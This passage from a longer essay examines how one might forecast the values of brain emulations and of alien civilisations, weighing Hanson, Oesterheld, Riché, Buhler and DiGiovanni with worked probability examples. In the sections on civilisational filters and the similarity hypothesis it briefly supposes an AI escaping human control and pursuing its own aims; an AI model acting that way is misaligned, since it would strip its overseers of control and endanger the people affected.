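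The inferences depend on light regulation to different degrees. A minimum wage would remove the reason to expect farmers' values, and a ban on deletion would weaken the selection for ems who accept spurs. Ems would not need meat under either rule, so the argument about animals would still apply. In a well-regulated em society, it would also no longer conflict with the argument from poverty, because on Hanson's theory rich ems should be more like foragers, and so more troubled by violence against animals.

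### Social science in an unfamiliar society

Some critics doubt that today's social science could describe ems at all. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, a response to the physicist Richard Jones's review of the book, Hanson pointed out that economists apply economics to past and distant societies with different technology, and that anthropologists think they can understand the cultures they visit. He would rather trust experts in each field than a general suspicion that their knowledge won't apply.

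This defends his economics better than his forecasts of values. The argument about wages depends only on cheap copies, competing suppliers and buyers who prefer to pay less, and economists have watched prices fall towards costs in many kinds of market. But the evidence linking poverty to farmers' values comes from societies in which people grow up, raise children and need food. Anthropologists can also correct a wrong idea about a culture by living in it, and economists can check their accounts of past societies against surviving records, but nobody can yet do either with ems.

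### Will there be an age of em?

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. In the 1980s biologists mapped the connections between a roundworm's 302 neurons, but researchers still can't reproduce all of the worm's behaviour on a computer. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how each neuron responds.

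Jones thinks emulation is harder still, because the brain processes information with molecules as well as with connections between neurons. Hanson replied that engineers need to reproduce only the features that carry signals, and that about 200,000 people already had artificial ears. But an artificial ear supplies an input to the brain, and copying memories and motives may be much harder. Caplan could believe in a 1 per cent chance of ems within a century, while Shulman cited a 2008 roadmap that suggested they might be feasible by the middle of this century.

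Other forms of AI seem likely to arrive before ems. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that his book describes what happens if ems are the first cheap AI with human-level abilities. Judging by earlier progress, he expected other AI research to be less than halfway to that level when ems arrived. His expectation now seems doubtful, because language models already write software and hold long conversations, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. AI might help neuroscientists build ems later. But if employers already had cheaper AI workers, they would have little reason to make millions of copies of anyone, and the competition that most of these inferences depend on might never begin.

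## From human values to the values of other civilisations

Ems would begin with human memories and motives, but a civilisation on another planet would share no history with us, and nobody has observed one. Oesterheld needs to estimate what such civilisations value because he wants us to cooperate with distant agents who reason as we do. He thinks the cooperators should all promote the same weighted mixture of everyone's values. According to CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, the ideal mixture would reflect how common each set of values is among them. (MSR is short for multiverse-wide superrationality, Oesterheld's original name for the idea.) If nine in ten cooperators wanted to spread happiness and one in ten wanted to preserve wilderness, someone who got the shares backwards would spend most of her effort on the wrong aim. Many people told Oesterheld that we should stick to our own values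 because we know so little about distant ones.

### Starting from humans or from causes

Oesterheld describes two ways to estimate the values of other civilisations. Researchers could study what humans value, especially humans who accept his argument for cooperating, and assume that others resemble them. Or they could study the processes that produce values, including biological evolution, cultural evolution and the creation of advanced AI, and work out what values these would produce elsewhere.

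Humans might be unusual, and many of the cooperators might be AIs or ems rather than evolved creatures. Modelling the causes of values avoids this problem. Oesterheld thinks this approach could in principle provide a good map of values across the universe, but he expects it to be very difficult in practice. For example, a scientist who knew only the chemistry of the early Earth could hardly have predicted that one of its species would bury its dead.

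He therefore suggests combining the two. Researchers would take a value that humans hold and ask whether evolution or culture would tend to favour it elsewhere. If so, the value should be common, but if humans acquired it by coincidence, it should be rare.

Researchers risk telling *just-so stories*, explanations that fit a known fact but are untested. For example, someone might argue that religion holds groups together and that united groups win wars, so aliens will be religious. If humans had turned out to have no religion, the same person could have argued that worship wastes time and food. Because this kind of reasoning could explain either outcome, it gives no reason to expect religion elsewhere. A better explanation would also make correct predictions about cases its inventor hadn't considered, such as other animals.

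Starting from human values also leaves out any value that no human holds. Oesterheld says researchers would have to find a way to come up with such values on their own. He found little earlier work on any of this.

### What people value at a distance

Only some human values are relevant to a civilisation we can never meet. Oesterheld distinguishes *near values*, which concern people and events close to us, from *far values*, which concern remote ones. An opinion on cannabis laws is closer to a far value, while unease about one's daughter smoking cannabis is a near value.

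Oesterheld bases the distinction on *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. They hold that people think about nearby things in concrete detail and about remote things abstractly, in terms of a few central features. Something can be remote because it is far away, lies in the distant future, is unlikely, or involves strangers, and according to the theory, people think about all of these in much the same way. Psychologists have hardly studied how people care about alien civilisations, so Oesterheld uses research on other remote things as a rough guide.

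He expects other intelligent species to have near and far values too, because concrete and abstract thinking serve different purposes. Every animal has to deal with its immediate surroundings, and many need to do nothing else. A species that builds a civilisation must also plan for next year's harvest and make tools for tasks that haven't come up yet, which requires ignoring details that may change.

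This is a good reason to expect abstract thinking in other civilisations, but it doesn't show which values such thinking would lead to. Two species could both think abstractly about distant planets, but one might want them full of happy creatures and the other might want them empty.

The human evidence is also mixed. Some experiments found that people who think abstractly give more weight to their moral views and less to convenience. Oesterheld notes that abstract thinking could either reveal people's real values or make them more hypocritical. Other researchers found that abstract thinking made people care less about loyalty, authority and purity. People are also more relativist about the actions of aliens and foreign cultures than about those of their own society. If aliens are like us in this, many of them may not have strong opinions about how we live.

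Oesterheld's evidence about what people want for remote societies comes mainly from a study by the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues (2013). They asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana, success against climate change, or a large increase in the number of atheists or Muslims. Participants judged how caring, moral and competent its members would be, what they would value, and how much crime, poverty and economic or technological progress there would be. For example, participants expected a more atheist society to be less friendly but more competent.

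Bain and colleagues then found that support for the change today was reliably associated with only one of these expectations, whether people in 2050 would be more caring and moral. Expectations about crime, poverty and technology mattered less or only in a few cases. If this holds for far values in general, people care more about whether distant strangers are good than about whether they are rich or safe. This surprised Oesterheld, who knew of no moral philosophers who had explicitly discussed judging outcomes by how virtuous people become.

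He has several reservations about the study. The researchers did not ask how well off people in 2050 would be overall, so participants may have cared about kindness only because kind people make others' lives better. Findings in social psychology often fail to replicate, and people may think differently about aliens than about their own country's future. "Moral" is also vague, since a devout Jain and a devout Salafi Muslim would disagree about what it means. He therefore treats the results as an illustration and doesn't think anyone should act on them yet.

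The study found a correlation, and people who already support legal marijuana may predict that it will make society kinder because they support it. In that case, we would learn little from their forecasts about what they want from a remote society.

Oesterheld also looked at the humans most likely to accept his argument. On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, users faced with a decision puzzle called Newcomb's problem chose the answer that fits his reasoning about ten times as often as the other. Members of this and related communities were overwhelmingly liberal and cared more about animals than most people in Western countries do. But among professional philosophers, the choice was almost unrelated to their other views, and he reports no correlation above 0.15. He warns that the first people to adopt an idea may be unusual, as computer users were in 1970. If a different group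 had discovered the argument first, the survey might have found different values.

### What one civilisation can show

Even perfect knowledge of human values would be knowledge of only one civilisation. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the next civilisation will have some trait that humans have, such as gratitude. She doesn't know what share of civilisations have it, so she begins by spreading her belief over all possible shares.

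Statisticians often represent such beliefs with a *Beta(a, a)* distribution. If *a* is small, she thinks that either nearly all civilisations have the trait or nearly none do, while if *a* is large, she thinks about half of them have it. Whatever *a* is, she initially gives any one civilisation a 50 per cent chance of having the trait. When she learns that humans have it, her probability for the next civilisation becomes (*a* + 1) / (2*a* + 1).

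| Value of *a* | Her belief before looking at humans | Chance that the next civilisation has the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The share is probably close to 0 or 100% | 92% |
| 1 | Every share is equally likely | 67% |
| 10 | The share is probably close to 50% | 52% |

The same fact raises her estimate by 42 percentage points in one case and by two in another. The human case can't show which of the three starting beliefs was right, because under all three, humans had a 50 per cent chance of having the trait. Only a second civilisation with no connection to ours could begin to show that.

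Until then, any reason for choosing one value of *a* has to come from a theory of what causes the trait. If the trait results from conditions that every civilisation faces, a small *a* makes sense, because the same causes should produce it nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere. If it depends on many local accidents, its presence in humans is much weaker evidence that other civilisations have it.

For very specific traits, even a starting probability of 50 per cent is too high. A forecaster couldn't give each of a thousand holy books an even chance of being the next civilisation's main scripture. If she began with a one-in-a-million chance for the Bible, a similar formula might double her estimate to two in a million after she learned about Christianity, which is still negligible.

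She could get a higher probability by describing the trait more broadly. For example, Christians' reverence for the Bible could be described as having a sacred text or, more broadly still, as having traditions they want to keep. A broader description is more likely to fit another civilisation, but it gives less information about what that civilisation would want.

Having a trait sometimes gives us no information about how common it is, because nobody without it could ask the question. Only beings with some form of language can wonder how common language is, so they will always find that their own species has it, whether almost every intelligent species does or only one in a billion.

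Compassion may have a weaker version of the same problem. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, suspects that humans are unusually compassionate and says this is why he is asking about other species' compassion (quoted in Maxime Riché, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, 2025). He thinks a civilisation descended from bonobos might be more compassionate than ours, but one descended from chimpanzees or killer whales might be much less so.

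Suppose that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of civilisations are compassionate. A civilisation picked at random is four times as likely to be compassionate in the first case as in the second. But if compassionate civilisations are three times as likely as others to ask the question, they make up 92 per cent of those asking in the first case and 43 per cent in the second, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.2. If only compassionate civilisations ask, the ratio falls to 1, and human compassion is no evidence for either share.

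### Would evolution repeat itself?

Biologists call it *convergent evolution* when separate lineages evolve similar features. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens, although their last common ancestor had at most a very simple light-sensitive organ. In *Life's Solution* (2003), the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued that such cases are so common that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum applied similar reasoning to other planets in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020). He expects natural selection to operate wherever there is complex life, so alien animals should face some of the same problems as animals on Earth and solve some of them in the same ways.

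Social behaviour has also evolved repeatedly. Ants, termites, snapping shrimps and naked mole-rats all have colonies in which most members help a few others breed. Vampire bats that have fed well share blood with hungry companions, and they are more likely to feed those who have fed them before.

The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak summarised in 2006 when such reciprocity can last. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by *c* and raises the other animal's by *b*, and that after each meeting there is a probability *w* that the two will meet again. Two animals that always return help will meet 1 / (1 − *w*) times on average, so each can expect to gain (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*). A cheat gains *b* once and then nothing, because its partner stops helping. Animals therefore do better by returning help than by cheating if *w* is greater than *c* / *b*. If *b* is three times *c*, for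 example, the chance of meeting again must be more than one in three.

This calculation doesn't depend on human biology, so it should apply equally to creatures with a different chemistry, if they can recognise one another and meet repeatedly. This makes reciprocity a better candidate for a widespread trait than, say, a taste for music. Curry's surveys found that people in most societies approve of returning favours, but the calculation gives a reason to expect the practice beyond our species.

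However, it doesn't prove that reciprocity will appear. A population in which nobody helps anybody is also stable, because the first helper would give something up and get nothing back. Members of an intelligent species might also cooperate because they are close relatives, as ants do. They could be devoted to their own colony and have no idea of owing a stranger a favour.

A species could also practise reciprocity without valuing it. Humans often feel grateful to people who can do nothing more for them, but a species without such feelings would gain as much from repeated exchanges by helping only when it expected to benefit. The difference would matter when such a species met someone too weak to return its help.

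Critics of Conway Morris think chance matters much more. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that replaying the history of life from an early point would almost certainly not produce humans again. Eyes have evolved many times, but a species that builds radio telescopes has evolved only once in roughly four billion years. The biologist Jonathan Losos takes a middle position in *Improbable Destinies* (2017). He studied lizards that evolved the same few body shapes separately on different Caribbean islands, but he notes that closely related species are more likely to converge because they start with similar genes and bodies.

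Galton's problem applies to animals as well as societies, because all known life on Earth descends from a common ancestor. Versions of the same gene, for example, help form the eyes of octopuses and humans. Ten cases of convergence on Earth are therefore weaker evidence about another planet than ten cases on ten planets would be.

The evidence for convergence is weaker still for *impartial* concern, which extends to strangers as much as to friends. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that Western Europeans became unusually impartial partly because the medieval Church banned marriage between cousins and so weakened extended families. If he is right, another civilisation could easily develop without such a change. But Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, points out that economic causes common to many civilisations may produce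 impartial cultures. He adds that arguments on either side rest on humans, the only example we have of a species that might settle space.

### Which civilisations last

To predict the values of other civilisations, researchers would need to know both which values evolve and which civilisations survive. Our galaxy has so many stars and planets that some scientists expect it to contain other technological civilisations, yet nobody has detected one. This mismatch is the *Fermi paradox*. Hanson's explanation is a *Great Filter*, at least one step between lifeless matter and a space-faring civilisation that is very hard to pass.

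An early filter, such as the difficulty of forming the first cell, would make civilisations rare without favouring any particular values. A later filter could change which values are common, as Oesterheld explains in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*.

| What stops most civilisations | Which ones Oesterheld expects to gain influence |
|---|---|
| War with weapons of mass destruction | Peaceful ones |
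| Dangers that require large-scale cooperation, such as climate change | Cautious ones that coordinate well |
| Lack of interest in settling space | Adventurous ones |
| Asteroids and exploding stars | None in particular |

Losing control of AI could have a similar effect, although it doesn't explain why we see no other civilisations, because the AI might settle space itself. Oesterheld expects this danger to favour careful, well-coordinated and peaceful civilisations, since an arms race would make AI harder to control. Civilisations with many ems may also be better at controlling AI. Other catastrophes might change a civilisation's values without destroying it.

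How much a filter changes the distribution of values depends on how much survival rates differ between civilisations with different values. Suppose half of all civilisations are peaceful, and 20 per cent of these survive the invention of nuclear weapons, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Peaceful civilisations will make up 80 per cent of the survivors. But if 99.9 per cent of each kind die out, half of the survivors will still be peaceful, even though the filter is much more severe.

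Filters can also offset each other. If peaceful civilisations are only a quarter as likely as the others to want to settle space, the advantage they gained by avoiding war disappears, and half the civilisations that settle space will be peaceful. This second filter would be in line with Buhler's thesis that agents whose values favour expansion end up controlling more resources.

A civilisation can be peaceful without being kind. Oesterheld lists democracy, tolerance, capitalism, world government and global authoritarianism among the traits that might go with peace. In reply to a suggestion that only cooperative species could settle space, Tomasik pointed out that rulers might suppress fighting by force, or that people might be loyal to their own group and indifferent to everyone else. A filter that eliminates warlike civilisations could therefore leave some that most humans would find appalling.

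Nobody knows which filter operates, if any. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that scientists are so unsure how often life and intelligence arise that an empty sky shouldn't surprise them. If so, the empty sky is weak evidence for a late filter. Oesterheld calls his claims speculative and doesn't expect them to have strong practical implications without more work. Humans have not yet passed any late filters, so studying humans shows what a civilisation is like before this selection has finished.

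### The hypothesis that civilisations are similar

Riché argues that evolution and selection may leave less room for variety than people think. In his introduction to the subject, he proposes that any space-faring civilisation humanity creates would produce about as much value per unit of resources as those that others create. Later in the series, he guesses that the others would produce 95 to 99 per cent as much, though he calls the guess speculative.

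He relies partly on the *principle of mediocrity*, the idea that we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence otherwise. Since we can hardly predict what humans will do with the galaxy, he thinks we would need strong evidence that humans are abnormal before expecting other civilisations to do better or worse.

He also argues that most of the universe's resources will go to the winners of a series of races. The first race is won by the form of life that produces civilisations fastest and most often, which he thinks is probably based on carbon and water. Later races take place between planets, species, regions, states and companies, and the last is between the individuals who influence the first superintelligent AIs. He suggests there might be ten to 10,000 such individuals on Earth. He expects these winners to resemble their counterparts elsewhere. He also expects scarcity to lead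 most civilisations to adopt some form of property rights, and the need for joint projects to lead them to punish people who don't contribute.

The early stages of this argument draw on chemistry and biology, but the later ones look more like just-so stories. Riché expects the winning companies to value science, measure performance carefully and pay their best workers far more than others. This resembles today's technology industry, which is the only one anyone has observed. Winning a race also depends more on abilities than on particular aims. For example, a scientist could be clever, rich and good at working in teams whether they wanted to end suffering or to be worshipped.

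The hypothesis is also compatible with civilisations holding different values, because it compares the expected value of their futures. Suppose a human future and an alien future each have a 50 per cent chance of being worth 100 and are otherwise worth nothing. Both have an expected value of 50, but if their fates are independent, there is a 50 per cent chance that one will be worth 100 and the other nothing. Riché's argument from mediocrity could therefore succeed even if values differed enormously between civilisations.

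People who judge a future by human values have a reason to reject mediocrity. Lukas Finnveden points out that if there are no moral facts for everyone to discover, a human is more likely to share the values of other humans than those of aliens. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz similarly argue that even our considered preferences probably depend on human brains and cultures. If humans had a 10 per cent chance of creating the future someone wants and aliens had a 1 per cent chance, the expected value of the aliens' future would be a tenth of ours, far below Riché's guess. Riché accepts that his hypothesis could fail in this way if people care only about their own precise values, aliens' values are more varied, and humans succeed in building a civilisation that acts on human values. Buhler would object to an earlier step, because he distinguishes having no idea which future is better from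 judging them equally good.

In a comment on his work, Riché also limits the argument to civilisations. He doesn't think an AI that escapes human control and pursues its own aims counts as a typical member of this group, and he expects releasing one to be strongly negative. But some alien civilisations may have lost control of their AIs too. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to create superintelligent AI and thinks its values may differ from those of its makers. The comparison then depends on whether humans are more or less likely than others to lose control of their AI. No one can estimate this from humanity alone, whose own outcome is still unknown.

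Riché's best-known estimate is that if humanity never settled space, other civilisations would eventually take 84 per cent of the resources we would have taken. He got this figure by measuring areas on a graph from an earlier model by Tristan Cook, and a more conservative model gave him 64 per cent. Both figures depend on how crowded space is and would be the same whatever the other civilisations valued.

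They also depend on an unusual way of making decisions. Riché assumes that a person should count the effects of choices made by exact copies of herself elsewhere in the universe. Up to a point, a universe with more civilisations contains more of these copies, so this method gives crowded universes more weight. He says the claim that others would take most of the resources is mostly incorrect for someone who counts only the direct effects of her own choices. Ord thinks we are probably alone in the part of the universe that we could affect, in which case nobody else would take those resources.

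To estimate how much value would be lost if humanity never settled space, Riché multiplies 84 per cent by the value others would produce with the same resources, relative to humans. If others produced 90 per cent as much value as humans, which is a cautious figure, they would make up about 76 per cent of the loss. If they produced only 20 per cent as much, they would make up about 17 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on the similarity hypothesis, which has much less support than the astronomical models.

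### Which human values are likely to be common

Some human values depend on conditions that many civilisations could share, while others depend on events that happened only on Earth. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other beings, such as innocent ones who can return a favour, but he is sure that they care less than humans about the Bible or the United States. He allows that a few may care about these a great deal, as we would expect if the universe is large enough to contain planets almost identical to Earth.

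Many civilisations may share a type of value, such as loyalty, but direct it at different things. Oesterheld quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who observes that American conservatives mainly respect the authorities of their own group and are happy for Iranians to defy theirs. A forecaster might reasonably expect aliens to be loyal to something or to hold something sacred, but could hardly guess what.

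Even when an ideal is widely shared, people can disagree about what it requires. Many progressives think large differences in wealth are unfair, while many libertarians think it unfair to take wealth from the rich. Both groups care about fairness, so even if we could predict that aliens care about it too, we would not know how they would divide resources. Predicting that they have "some concern for others" is similarly vague, because that concern might extend only to children and close allies.

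| Human value | What another civilisation would probably need | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Returning favours | Individuals who recognise each other and meet repeatedly | Best |
| Concern for some others | Young who need care, or partners worth keeping | Good, but nobody knows who would be included |
| Equal concern for strangers | A favourable culture or economy, or reflection that leads there | Uncertain |
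| Respect for some authority or sacred thing | Groups that need leaders or shared symbols | Fair for the form, poor for the object |
| Rules about particular foods, clothes or marriages | A similar body, environment and history | Poor |
| Devotion to a particular religion or nation | Almost the same history | Worst |

Simple moral theories don't fit neatly into this ranking, because an idea can be easy to discover and still be unpopular. CLR suggests that many civilisations know about theories such as utilitarianism, which recommends producing as much welfare as possible, while few know about another planet's local values. But most humans who have heard of utilitarianism don't live by it, and the same may be true in other civilisations.

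Some customs are also more local than others. Oesterheld guesses that more civilisations value eternal flames than share any particular human religion, presumably because many peoples could independently think of keeping a fire alight. He still expects eternal flames to be less popular than justice, welfare and freedom.

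## How far these forecasts should move a probability

Before listing his forecasts about ems, Oesterheld advises readers to let the arguments shift probabilities by "single percentage points at most", because it is already very difficult to predict the values of ems on Earth and harder still to transfer the predictions to other civilisations.

The limit applies to arguments that use ems as clues to what civilisations elsewhere might value. Oesterheld doesn't extend it to every claim about other civilisations. He is sure, for instance, that extraterrestrials care less about the Bible than humans do. One item on the list seems to exceed the limit, though, because he thinks it obvious that ems would reject the idea that a mind matters less if it runs on a computer.

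He doesn't say whether the limit applies to each argument or to all of them together, or what probability readers should start from. Both greatly affect how far the arguments could move that probability.

### The strength of a small shift

To work out how strong an argument must be to produce a given shift, it helps to use *odds*, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of the evidence converts old odds into new ones:

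new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 50 per cent corresponds to odds of 1, and 52 per cent to odds of 52/48, or about 1.08. An argument that moves someone from 50 to 52 per cent therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.08. Moving from 1 to 2 per cent adds only half as many percentage points but multiplies the odds by about 2.

| Starting probability | Ratio needed to add 1 point | Ratio needed to add 3 points |
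|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| 1% | 2.02 | 4.13 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 32 |

Taken literally, Oesterheld's wording would allow very strong arguments for unlikely claims. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 3.1 per cent takes stronger evidence than the nuclear experts' forecasts about Pakistan, which had a likelihood ratio of about 20. He presumably meant claims that start nearer 50 per cent. From 50 per cent, the largest shift he allows is nine percentage points, which takes a likelihood ratio of 1.44.

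A sensible argument can have a ratio as low as 1.08 because people can find sensible arguments for many false claims. Suppose that forecasters could find a plausible argument for 65 per cent of the true claims about a future society's values and for 60 per cent of the false ones. Finding such an argument would then have a ratio of 65/60, or 1.08. Keynes had a plausible argument that rich people would work much less, and there are plausible arguments both that ems would care more about animals and that they would care less.

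Nobody has measured the real percentages. To distinguish 65 from 60 per cent with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need about 750 old arguments for forecasts that came true and another 750 for forecasts that failed. The famous cases are too few to establish whether the typical ratio is 1, 1.08 or 1.5, so Oesterheld's limit is a judgement.

### Adding weak arguments together

Twenty independent arguments for the same claim, each with a ratio of about 1.08, would together multiply the odds by about 5, raising a probability of 50 per cent to about 83 per cent. If Oesterheld meant his limit to apply to each argument separately, it would therefore allow a fairly confident forecast.

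The arguments on his list can't be added up like this, because most of them concern different values. A reason to expect ems to care less about nature isn't evidence about whether they would be patriotic.

Arguments about the same value often conflict. Three items on the list suggest that ems would be more compassionate than humans: engineers could adjust them to be friendly, most would have no children, and castrating male ems in some way might make them more sympathetic. Another three suggest the opposite: ems would rarely suffer, poverty might make them less troubled by violence, and the first countries and parents to let children be scanned might be ruthless. If all six arguments were equally strong, they would not change the probability.

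Many of the arguments also depend on the same assumptions. Suppose that all twenty supported one claim, but only in a scenario with a 30 per cent chance, such as an age of em with little regulation. If the claim's probability is 83 per cent in that scenario and stays at 50 per cent in all others, its overall probability is 0.3 × 83 + 0.7 × 50, or about 60 per cent. Even if more arguments of this kind made the claim certain within the scenario, its overall probability would be only 65 per cent.

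### Transferring a forecast to another civilisation

An argument about the values of ems on Earth is much weaker evidence about the values of a distant civilisation. Suppose the argument adds 10 percentage points to the probability that ems here would hold a particular value. If another civilisation has a 20 per cent chance of going through an age of em, and a 50 per cent chance that the same cause would then operate there, the argument shifts the forecast for that civilisation by 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 percentage point. If ems' values had only an even chance of surviving the later arrival of more advanced AI, the shift would be half a percentage point.

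These figures are illustrative, and the second should vary between arguments. The argument that ems would care more about animals relies on cognitive dissonance, a feature of human psychology that another species might lack. The argument that ems would accept short-lived copies relies instead on competition, which would eliminate reluctant workers whatever their species. Arguments that rely on competition should therefore transfer better to other civilisations, provided those civilisations have competitive markets.

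The calculation also counts every civilisation equally. Oesterheld points out that people making a compromise usually weight each party's interests in proportion to its power. If civilisations with ems made up a fifth of the total but controlled half of the resources, the weighted forecast would shift by 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points.

### The case for larger shifts

In *Predicting what future people value*, Buhler argues that future values could be both different from ours and predictable, whereas sceptics expect them to be either like ours or unpredictable. He also argues that researchers have already made significant progress in studying them. Inglehart's 1971 forecast supports the first claim, at least over a few decades.

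When a reader asked Buhler what progress he meant, he cited Bostrom's essay on human evolution and a 1998 paper by Hanson on the race to settle space. Both explore how competition might favour some values over others. Buhler conceded that they hadn't made "successful predictions", but thought they had identified important considerations. Identifying considerations is a reason to do more research, but it doesn't show how far anyone's probabilities should move.

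Buhler can be right that the research is worthwhile even if most shifts are small. Suppose research would raise the probability of a correct claim about some future value from 50 to 90 per cent if that value is predictable, and leave it at 50 per cent if it isn't. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the value is predictable, and nobody can tell in advance whether it is, the claim should get a probability of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 54 per cent. A four-point shift could be worth paying for if the decision was important enough.

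In his later comment, which was more sympathetic to the sceptics, Buhler considered whether evolution might one day make people support the abolition of suffering. He thought this would happen only in worlds very different from ours, where the opposite might also happen and our opinion about which is more likely "is worth nothing". On that view, the evolutionary argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the probability.

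Hanson is more confident than either of them. According to *Book Review*, a review of *The Age of Em*, he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent overall. This doesn't contradict Oesterheld, because an analysis can be useful without making any single claim much more probable. The reviewer accepts that these figures aren't overconfident but finds the book's level of detail strange. He compares the book with predictions by the American writer John Elfreth Watkins, which Hanson gives as an example of accurate forecasting. Watkins was mostly right when he predicted slight improvements on the technology of his time, but he also expected the letters C, X and Q to disappear.

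A forecaster can be more confident in broad claims than in detailed ones. She might be 80 per cent sure that another civilisation punishes cheats. If she adds four details about who punishes them and how, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right if the claims before it are right, her confidence in the whole description should fall to about 19 per cent.

They can also draw on more kinds of evidence. A mathematical model, animal behaviour and comparisons of human societies all support the expectation that other civilisations return favours. If these three were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, together they would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 80 per cent. They aren't fully independent, since the animals and the societies all come from one planet, so the true shift should be smaller. But it could still exceed Oesterheld's limit for ems, and the expectation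 could be correct even if no civilisation had ems.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Starting from 50 per cent means treating a claim as equally likely to be true or false. Someone who has no idea what aliens value might think that this assumes too much knowledge. Under *deep uncertainty*, people can't agree on or justify a model of the situation or the probabilities to put into it. Some philosophers think that a person in this position should use a set of probabilities instead of one, an approach called *imprecise probability*.

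Suppose that every probability from 30 to 70 per cent seems reasonable. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.08 raises the lower end to about 32 per cent and the upper end to about 72 per cent, so the range is still about 40 percentage points wide. It would take 11 independent arguments of this strength to raise the lower end to about 50 per cent.

The strength of the argument may also be uncertain. If its ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.5, the forecaster's range of reasonable probabilities would become about 26 to 78 per cent, which is wider than before she heard the argument. Widening the range can be the right response to an argument that shows how many ways a society's values can change.

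The ends of the range are arbitrary too, since nobody can explain why it should stop at 30 rather than 28. Supporters of imprecise probability can answer that a range with arbitrary ends still misrepresents their ignorance less than a single number does.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

People who can't say which probabilities are reasonable may also be unable to say which of their actions would do more good. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) distinguishes two versions of this problem. In *simple cluelessness*, there is no reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour either option. For example, helping someone across a road might eventually change who is born, but so might not helping, and the unknown good and bad effects seem equally likely. In *complex cluelessness*, people have reasons to expect better effects from each option but don't know how to weigh those reasons. Forecasts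 about ems and animals raise the complex version because there are specific reasons on both sides.

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the problem is more fundamental, because there are many important possibilities that no one has thought of, or that we have thought of only vaguely. He calls this *unawareness*. The third essay in his series on the subject, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), sets out a method for people who want to help everyone affected by their actions, however distant.

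Someone applying DiGiovanni's rule would list the possible outcomes they know of and add a *catch-all* for any they have missed. They would then consider more specific versions of each outcome, and all the reasonable ways of assigning probabilities to them. For each reasonable set of probabilities, they would calculate the *expected value* of each action, which is its average result weighted by probability. Under the rule, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value for every reasonable set of probabilities.

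Suppose a project would do 10 units of good if a forecast about a civilisation's values was right, and 10 units of harm if it was wrong. If reasonable probabilities for the forecast range from 30 to 70 per cent, the project's expected value ranges from −4 to +4. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.08 in the forecast's favour shifts that range to about −3.7 to +4.3. Some reasonable probabilities still favour the project and others favour doing nothing, so the rule neither ranks one option above the other nor implies that they are equally good.

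Unawareness makes the range hard to narrow, partly because the ideas people happen to think of are a biased sample. DiGiovanni mentions that people may notice possibilities that make action look worthwhile, that suit their interests or that their friends discuss. Oesterheld's list has a similar weakness because it comes largely from one book by an economist. An anthropologist might have described different changes in ems' values, perhaps some in the opposite direction.

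In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) concludes that a wish to do the most good for everyone doesn't justify preferring any action to any other, but says people would still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

This conclusion is about comparing actions by all their consequences, so some forecasts of values may still be useful. Someone could have good evidence that most civilisations return favours and still have no idea whether helping those civilisations would do more good than harm overall.

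### Replies to the argument

Greaves and MacAskill don't think imprecision defeats the case for trying to improve the distant future. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work to reduce the risks of AI saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that such work could backfire, for instance by making AI companies complacent. Greaves and MacAskill's argument is even harder to apply to alien values, because people agree less about which probabilities are unreasonable.

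Another reply is that a guess need only be slightly better than chance to be worth following. An argument with a ratio of 1.08 would provide such a guess. DiGiovanni objects that we have no direct evidence that our guesses about total consequences are better than chance, and that near-term forecasting success is weak evidence that they are. Forecasters of values face a similar objection, since social scientists struggled to beat simple rules even a year ahead. The objection leaves someone who thinks the ratio is 1.08 and someone who thinks it is 0.95 without a way to settle their disagreement, but it doesn't show that the true ratio is 1.

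Some critics think the argument would also make ordinary decisions impossible, since people choose careers and spouses without foreseeing every consequence. DiGiovanni accepts that people can often make these choices sensibly, because they understand familiar situations well enough that the details they miss don't change the answer. Buhler questions where this familiarity ends. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, he objects to the most radical version of the argument and says a person could justifiably trust a best guess in at least some contrived situations.

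West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats the problem as a lack of time to think. People may know the relevant facts without having worked out everything that follows from them. In his model, they can estimate how much they have missed and keep thinking until little remains. More thinking could help with ems, where many implications of cheap copying are still unexplored. It would help less with aliens, because thinking cannot replace observing a second civilisation.

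West's essay was one of 76 entries in a competition for replies to DiGiovanni. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges, including DiGiovanni, found promising ideas but did not significantly change their minds.

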